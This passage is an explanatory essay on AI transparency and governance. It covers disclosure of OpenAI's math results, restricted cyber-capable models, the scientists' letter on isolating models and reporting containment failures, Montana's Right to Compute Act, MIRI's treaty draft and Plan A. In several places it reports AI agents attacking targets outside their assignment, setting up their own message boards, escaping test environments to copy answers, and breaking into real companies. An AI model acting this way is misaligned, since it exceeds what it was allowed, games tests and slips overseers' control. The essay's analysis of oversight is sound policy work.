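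Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has good support, but the paper explaining why it is true still needs ordinary review.

The three researchers also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully. They prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can solve in general. This result concerns the worst case, so careful people can still translate a particular paper well, but they can't rely on a program to guarantee that the translation is faithful.

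Outsiders could discover the mismatch because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code. They also had help from a public model, GPT-6 Astra, which located the extra derivative in less than four minutes when Bastounis and colleagues told it their concern about the first estimate.

### How the model found the proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who or what produced it, whereas biologists could not test AlphaFold 3's reported accuracy without the program. But a correct proof is not evidence for OpenAI's account of how its model found it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every October result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of work in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician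 at MIT quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised people to treat the single-agent claim "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

OpenAI had received advice on what to disclose. It had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they signed nothing limiting what they may say, apart from ordinary confidentiality terms. In September, after more than 600 people had replied to its survey, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

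| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it an internal frontier model |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems |
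| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Did so for about 42% of the main results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |

The number of problems attempted is especially useful. Willison (2026) had pointed out that OpenAI gave a price of under $2,000 for each of its August results without saying how often it had spent that much and failed. If each October family came from one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the 4,000. If failed attempts took as much computing power as successful ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per family, not three. Both figures are rough because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and may have solved other problems.

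There seems to be no safety reason for withholding most of the missing details. Neither the model's name nor a request to prove a theorem would help an attacker. thezvi quotes a line from OpenAI's prompt telling the model to solve each problem even if it was "open", and that line reveals nothing dangerous. The cost of each result might interest a competitor.

The case for withholding the model itself is stronger, because a general system that can do research mathematics may also be good at attacking computers. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is "working to responsibly release" the model, but it has given no date. A company can evidently disclose its prompts and spending while restricting the model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography, where misuse is a more obvious danger, and Willison could still quote from Anthropic's prompts and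 report that the company had spent $100,000.

### Independent checking and human understanding

By early November, mathematicians had checked only a small part of the October release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Engadget reported that AGMAI had confirmed the results, but according to IBTimes Australia, the group had not endorsed them. Its task was to advise on how to publish them.

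According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians had spent longer on the Navier–Stokes paper and generally believed the proof to be correct, but had learned little from its 166 pages. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. This is a loss even if the proof is correct, because mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use elsewhere.

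On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another Clay problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Such a review might have caught the wrong sign in the October manuscripts. But OpenAI has already claimed the result in public, and nobody outside the review can test that claim. OpenAI could have avoided this by announcing the result after the review.

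Announcing results without proofs can also waste other people's work. In September, OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. Until October, doctoral students could not know whether they were working on one of those problems.

AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but would prefer that they stop testing advanced problems on private models. "Mathematicians did not ask for this", in *The Indian Express*, describes AGMAI's fear of a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, goes further. It rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and called the publication of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

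This objection is about who does mathematics and who understands it, so more Lean proofs would not answer it. Giving outside mathematicians the model would help with the first concern, but they would still have to understand its output. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, favours lasting partnerships between universities and industry, guided by mathematicians. It also favours using formal proof to supplement existing practice.

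### Access to Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI had a clearer safety reason to restrict Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, because both models are good at finding and exploiting software faults. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations on September 3 and then began offering it to paying ChatGPT users, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level and reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

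OpenAI's approach is more useful to researchers outside computer security. Bastounis and colleagues could use Astra to examine a proof, but a mathematician outside Anthropic's programme could not use Mythos Preview for the same harmless purpose. Security researchers without special access gain less from OpenAI's approach, since the public model refuses much of the work they need. They also cannot rerun Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the GLM-5.3 half of Anthropic's comparison between the two models, but only people Anthropic had admitted could repeat the Mythos Preview half.

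Specialist testers sometimes get more access than the public. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). People with only the filtered version could not have measured this.

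Governments also help decide who gets access to private models. In June, after the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, executives and technical leaders from the United States and allied countries signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking officials to lift the controls and adopt "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. The government also blocked American laboratories from giving the UK institute early access to models until October 11, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Export controls may keep a dangerous model from hostile users, but blocking an allied government's safety testers also excludes people who might find the model's faults before release.

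### Laboratories that publish less

Companies have also become more secretive about their own research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months and had made its approval process stricter. Current and former researchers told the newspaper about the changes, which it reported were meant to preserve Google's competitive edge. Unlike OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, this kind of delay gives outsiders nothing to study in the meantime. It also depends on a paper's strategic value, so it is as long for a harmless discovery as for a dangerous one.

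The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a wider decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it, scoring companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose a great deal.

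Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their use of computing power and how people use their models. Keeping training methods private has some safety justification, since detailed instructions could help a less careful group build an equally capable system. That argument is weak for usage figures, which don't show a competitor how to build a model and could help outsiders notice misuse. Commercial reasons explain more of the secrecy, since details about training data may expose a company to copyright claims and usage figures may help its rivals find customers.

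### METR's questions to the companies

An outside assessor can ask companies for information they have not published. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR relied on companies' answers to a fixed set of questions, and the companies could redact material. Asking every company the same questions makes their answers easier to compare and can bring out facts they would not volunteer. But Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, says in her account of the exercise that it left little room to discover unknown problems.

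A questionnaire covers only what its writers thought to ask about. Someone writing one in the spring could have asked whether a company's agents had ever escaped a test, but probably not whether they had set up their own message boards. OpenAI's agents did set up such boards during the July attack on Hugging Face, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Investigators can notice such behaviour if they can read the original records and follow up anything odd. The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion calls for auditors inside AI companies, who could work in this way.

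Readers also cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret, an attack method or an embarrassing result. An assessor who has seen the full answer can reduce this problem by stating what kind of material is missing and whether it changes the conclusion. Readers would then know how far to trust the rest without companies having to reveal their secrets.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

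On October 13 about 400 scientists published an open letter calling on organisations to isolate models that can carry out cyberattacks, but to make public any failure of that isolation. Hinton and Bengio signed it. By October 19 the letter had 499 signatories, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

The signatories' first recommendation is that anyone developing, testing or deploying such models should "initially default to air gapping", which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks. They also want an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

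The signatories argue for isolation partly because nobody can reliably foresee whether a model will pursue a goal its makers did not intend. They think a model's permissions should reflect that uncertainty. They also blame ordinary carelessness, describing some of the recent breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports. LeCun, who did not sign the letter, likewise attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures. His explanation is compatible with the recommendation, because a disconnected test environment also protects outsiders from an engineer's mistake.

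A model isolated from the internet is less useful because it cannot search the web or use outside services, and tests of it may miss behaviour that appears only online. Developers also cannot isolate downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to InfoCom, Kimi K3 got around the limits of one test environment and copied answers from GitHub.

Reporting failures is easier to justify. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, it found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. Two of those companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared the proposed registry to aircraft accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. He thought countries could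 share such reports without adopting the same regulations.

This is a much narrower demand than total research transparency, since a company could report how a model escaped without publishing the model's weights or training methods. But the letter has no legal force, and "eventually" sets no deadline. Some delay is reasonable, because a report that describes an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. Without a time limit, though, a company could keep an embarrassing failure secret long after fixing it.

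## Montana's computing law and two treaty proposals

The scientists who signed the October letter wanted developers to isolate dangerous models but could not require it. Governments can, though people disagree about how far they should limit computing and research. In 2025 Montana passed a law that makes it harder for state and local officials to restrict computing. The same year, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, drafted a treaty that would prohibit large training runs and some research. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, proposed an international slowdown in which nearly all AI research would be public.

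### The test in Montana's act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how the state, its counties and its towns may restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Any restriction that infringes the fundamental rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The government therefore has to show that it needs the restriction to serve a purpose of the highest importance, and that the restriction goes no further than it must. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights, and governments often lose.

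The definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and almost anything else that handles data. The act lists four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
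- preventing nuisances caused by data centres

The list is open, so a court could accept other interests. An earlier draft, also published by the Montana Legislature, recognised only interests in "public health or safety". Lawmakers dropped those words, so officials can cite more purposes.

If Montana wanted to require a licence for training very large models, its lawyers could easily argue that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest. It would be much harder to prove that the licence is necessary if nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms, and both that standard and Montana's test are hard to apply to unforeseen harms. The act's preamble does mention that industry leaders think some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to the public.

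The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception. In the act's findings, the legislature asserts that the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution already include a right to compute. If the state's courts agreed, later legislatures could not remove that right just by passing a statute. The act does not change federal law, so it would not protect anyone in Montana from a restriction passed by Congress.

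### AI in critical infrastructure

The act places one duty on people who use AI. If an AI system makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" and controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, its operator must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised standard, such as the AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An operator that has prepared a plan under federal rules has met this duty.

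The bill originally required a way to shut the AI down, but lawmakers removed this requirement before they passed the final text. The change has caused some confusion. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* records that the governor signed the bill on April 16, but still lists it under a title that mentions shutdowns. *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) describes a mandatory shutdown mechanism as part of the law.

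The remaining duty is light. An operator does not have to write the policy until it has put the system into use, and the act does not define "consequential decision". Most chatbots are exempt if their terms of use forbid unlawful content.

### Supporters and critics of the act

The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, called it a key step in defending individual liberty and wanted every Montanan to be able to "access and control the tools of the future". The preamble gives economic growth, national security and an advantage over hostile countries as further reasons for the law. It also criticizes federal and state governments for increasingly proposing far-reaching limits on private computing. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the idea, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute and thinks the act fills a gap in AI law.

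Zhukova doubts that the act is ready for use. It creates no agency to protect the right and sets no penalties for officials who violate it or operators who ignore the infrastructure rule. People would have to go to court, and she expects long disputes over questions that the legislature could have answered. This criticism is stronger for the infrastructure rule than for the right. Courts regularly enforce constitutional rights without a special agency because people harmed by a rule have a reason to sue, but nobody has the same reason to sue a water company that hasn't written its risk policy, at least until something goes wrong.

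Zhukova compares the act with Arkansas's Right to Mine Act of 2023, which protected people who use computers to produce cryptocurrency. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution.

### Source code as speech

The link between computing and free expression goes back to disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as something like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein* that his source code was protected expression and that the licence rule unlawfully restrained it. The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger* (2000), brought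 by a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also recognised that the government can have a reason to regulate code because code makes machines do things.

American governments can regulate computers, like other property, for many ordinary reasons and can take them for public use if they pay compensation. They need much stronger reasons to stop someone from publishing a program, because publishing it is a way of communicating with other programmers. An owner of computer chips might argue that losing them also limits expression, as a newspaper would if a state rationed ink. Montana's act makes that argument easier because it treats owning and using computers as part of both property rights and free expression.

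Model weights fall somewhere between the two. Open Future's essay argued that models communicate ideas, but nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, and people mostly want them for what they do.

### MIRI's limits on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose far-reaching restrictions on chips and research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on course to make such systems safe before building them, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every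 task.

Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see all the code and data. Such a run could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers also could not use more than 10^23 operations to further train a model that existed before the agreement.

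Developers have already trained models above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit in mid-2025. Since many of these models have open weights, Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them and aim only to prevent large modifications.

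To enforce the limits, governments would find and register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have 120 days to move larger groups into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Someone with an unregistered group of chips could therefore train small models freely but would need years to train a forbidden one.

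The United States and China would form the executive council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. Each could veto changes proposed by a technical body, although the head of that body could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Members would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting those countries' AI projects.

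Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They argue that if researchers cannot tell which training run will produce a dangerous model, governments should set the limit well below the level where they expect danger. This uncertainty is the main reason for the restriction in their draft, whereas in Montana it would make a restriction harder to defend.

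### Why better algorithms undermine a computing limit

A limit on computation is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10^24 operations when the agreement began would soon need far fewer.

| Years after the start | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
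|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | about 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | about 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | about 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | about 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | about 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | about 3 days |

After a little more than four years, someone could train the equivalent of a forbidden model without permission. Real chips seldom run at full speed, but even doubling the times would not keep the limit effective for long. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

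Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another such discovery might come without warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after governments banned large training runs. Researchers often need large experiments to test whether a method works at scale, so a limit on computation would probably slow the search for better methods too. The size of that slowdown is uncertain, and Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on it, so they propose restricting the research itself.

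### Restrictions on research

The draft would restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research into spreading training across many small sites and into improving AI chips and their manufacture. An international office would classify this research as either controlled, which it could monitor, or prohibited. Countries could not assist prohibited research in any way, including by "teaching" or "publishing" it, so a professor might break the rules by lecturing on it.

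Each country would name an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish those who broke them and provide a secure place to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But they estimate that the leading AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, and tens of millions of people may know the basics.

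The exemptions are fairly wide. People could keep using existing AI models and freely develop AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or robotics. The technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

However, a narrow purpose is hard to distinguish from a general advance. Google's researchers first tested the transformer on translation, and an official reading their paper in 2017 could reasonably have approved the design as a translation tool. The restrictions would also apply to safety research. The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each model took roughly 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Anyone repeating that experiment would need approval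 from both governments, and any new way of filtering the data would have to be on the approved list.

### Scientific freedom and enforcement

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it as the only way to keep the limit on computation from failing, and point to earlier controls. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, unless officials release it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use some of their inventions. In 1975, biologists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

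These examples show that governments and scientists have accepted such limits, but they are weaker evidence that the limits are lawful or effective. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional. Scher and colleagues also cite the encryption export rules, an awkward precedent because the government relaxed them while researchers were challenging them in court. A ban on publishing training methods would probably face the same challenge. The government could pay owners for their chips, but payment would not settle a free-speech objection.

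Another objection is that the agreement would give governments tools for repression, since officials would control the chips and monitor scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence, possibly one of a handful of company leaders, might hold enormous power. Their reply depends on superintelligence being close. If it is far off, citizens would live with the monitoring for decades to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent.

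Large secret projects would be hard to hide because they need many chips, buildings and people. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers could develop a new kind of AI on common hardware without anyone noticing. The research ban is therefore weakest against the discoveries that would most undermine the limit on computation. The ban could still help, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and a lone group would make slower progress if nobody else published.

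Parts of the draft may also be out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that models already in use could not substantially speed up AI research, so governments could concentrate on monitoring training. A year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision. If existing models can discover better algorithms, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder and more intrusive.

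They recognised that neither government was ready to sign, so they describe a staged approach that begins with building confidence and sharing information, the part of their proposal closest to Plan A.

### Plan A and total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this course Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among the six authors. They want several companies in several countries to develop AI under a slowdown that each side can verify, and to be open about "everything but the model weights".

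*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an arrangement in which everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and anyone could run any experiment that a company's researchers can run. Nobody, including the company's own staff, could view or copy the weights, and customers' data would stay private.

Companies would train new models in special research data centres under American and Chinese monitoring. Outsiders who could afford it could pay for computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models. This would give them much of the access that Pythia checkpoints give today, but the companies would not have to release the new models' weights. Other data centres would run the finished models for customers.

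To make theft harder, the research centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. The limit alone would not be enough, because a thief using the whole connection could copy a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in about 32 days if each parameter took up one byte. Publishing the data matters more, since the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research while thousands of people watched.

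### Why openness could make restraint possible

Neither government would slow down if it suspected the other of cheating. Under Plan A, the two governments would see each other's research and negotiate a ban on any practice that worried them. Many outside experts could then check the records for violations. Kokotajlo told Axios that these outsiders would "check the AI company's homework". Having many checkers makes cheating harder because someone who has studied how a small team of inspectors works still can't predict what all the others will look for. The plan also relies on deterrence, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction".

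Openness would also weaken the motive to race. AI companies now gain an advantage when they find a better algorithm and keep it secret. For example, a design that lets a model reason in streams of numbers instead of readable text might work better, but people could no longer read the model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Today a company may develop it for fear that a rival will do so first. If every rival would see the design immediately, the company would gain much less from it and could more easily leave it alone. Some motive would remain, because the company would still have a short advantage while rivals copied the work.

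The paper also calls for outsiders to help write the rules. Officials now depend on companies for the latest technical information, and those companies have an interest in light regulation. Academics with access to the research could point out mistakes in a company's argument that its system is safe. They could also look for hidden loyalties, meaning goals that a company or government has secretly trained into a model.

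Cotra found this attractive after running METR's risk assessment, in which she had to decide in advance what to ask the companies. She thinks researchers at competing companies would be especially good inspectors, because they have the expertise to recognise a violation and a reason to report it. Rules could also be simpler, because outsiders could object when a company broke the spirit of a rule but not its letter.

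### What total transparency would cost

Cotra calls the plan "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to disclose trade secrets worth enormous sums. The United States would also have to give up much of its lead over China, its main rival, in exchange for a promise of restraint, though it would keep any advantage in chips because the plan covers ideas, not hardware. Cotra expects governments to settle for something more limited, in which outside auditors see more than the public does. She works on such arrangements at METR and thinks they can achieve a lot, but she warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI systems.

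The plan would also help anyone developing AI in secret. Its authors guess that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to hidden projects under total transparency. About 47% would leak, mostly through what researchers remembered, if the research took place inside a secured site that let out only finished models, checked reports and the researchers themselves. If the researchers could neither leave nor communicate with the outside, about 14% would leak. These estimates are rough, and the authors say they are not security experts. They accept the extra leakage from full openness because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

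Published algorithms could also improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and securing newer weights would not prevent this. The authors hope to limit this danger by slowing the discovery of new algorithms and getting most improvement from larger computers. They also accept the drawback that companies may avoid testing for embarrassing behaviour if they must publish the results.

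### Where the three approaches conflict

| | Montana's act | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Private ownership and use of computers | Existing AI, small training runs and narrow applications | Public access to research |
| What it restricts | State and local rules | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | Secrecy, and whatever practices governments agree to ban |
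| What triggers a limit | A proven need | Crossing a fixed threshold or entering a listed field | An objection to research that others can see |
| Who decides | Courts | The United States and China, with a technical body | The United States and China, after public debate |
| How people enforce it | Lawsuits | Inspections, penalties and sanctions | Monitoring, public records and deterrence |

Montana's act and MIRI's draft conflict most clearly in principle. Under the draft, someone in Billings who owned 24 H100s, worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices, would have to move them to a declared facility. If the state ordered the move on its own, the owner could use the act to demand proof that it was necessary. But if the United States joined the agreement and Congress passed a law to carry it out, the act would still bind Montana's officials but would not help the owner, because it does not override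 federal law. The owner could ask for compensation under the US Constitution.

Owners of ordinary computers would notice little difference between the three. MIRI's draft does not restrict small training runs or small groups of chips, and Plan A mainly concerns large data centres. A student with a single graphics card could probably keep experimenting under any of them, unless MIRI's research ban covered the subject.

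MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about publication. If a researcher found a way to train a powerful model with a hundredth of the usual computation, MIRI's draft would have her report it through a secure channel, and publishing it could be a crime. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a discovery made at a leading company would quickly become public, and the governments would then discuss whether to ban its use. MIRI would also cap computing power, while the AI Futures Project would let it grow because inspectors can detect data centres more easily than new ideas.

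A critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted security clearances, as well as criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that these restrictions would have some benefits but would also damage public discussion of the risks. The author was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce that damage. Another participant asked what would happen after both governments had seen the secret algorithm, since either could then run it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from most criminals, but the two governments would still have reason to distrust each other.

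The effects of both proposals depend largely on whether new algorithms are dangerous without large computers. Another participant in the same discussion thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If that is right, a small group could do little with published algorithms, and inspectors could watch the large computers. But if one discovery could let an ordinary laboratory build superintelligence, Plan A would spread that discovery to everyone, and even MIRI's research ban might only postpone it.

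Governments could combine parts of the two proposals. They could show each other's inspectors all their research, publish safety tests and most methods, and withhold discoveries that sharply reduced the computation needed for a dangerous model. Someone would have to recognise those discoveries before publication, which is as hard as predicting a model's abilities from its design. Plan A also considers a complete halt, which its scenario calls Plan S, and one co-author wrote that this might even be better than Plan A. If governments expected to need MIRI's restrictions later, they would have to be careful about starting with full transparency, because they could never make a published algorithm secret again.
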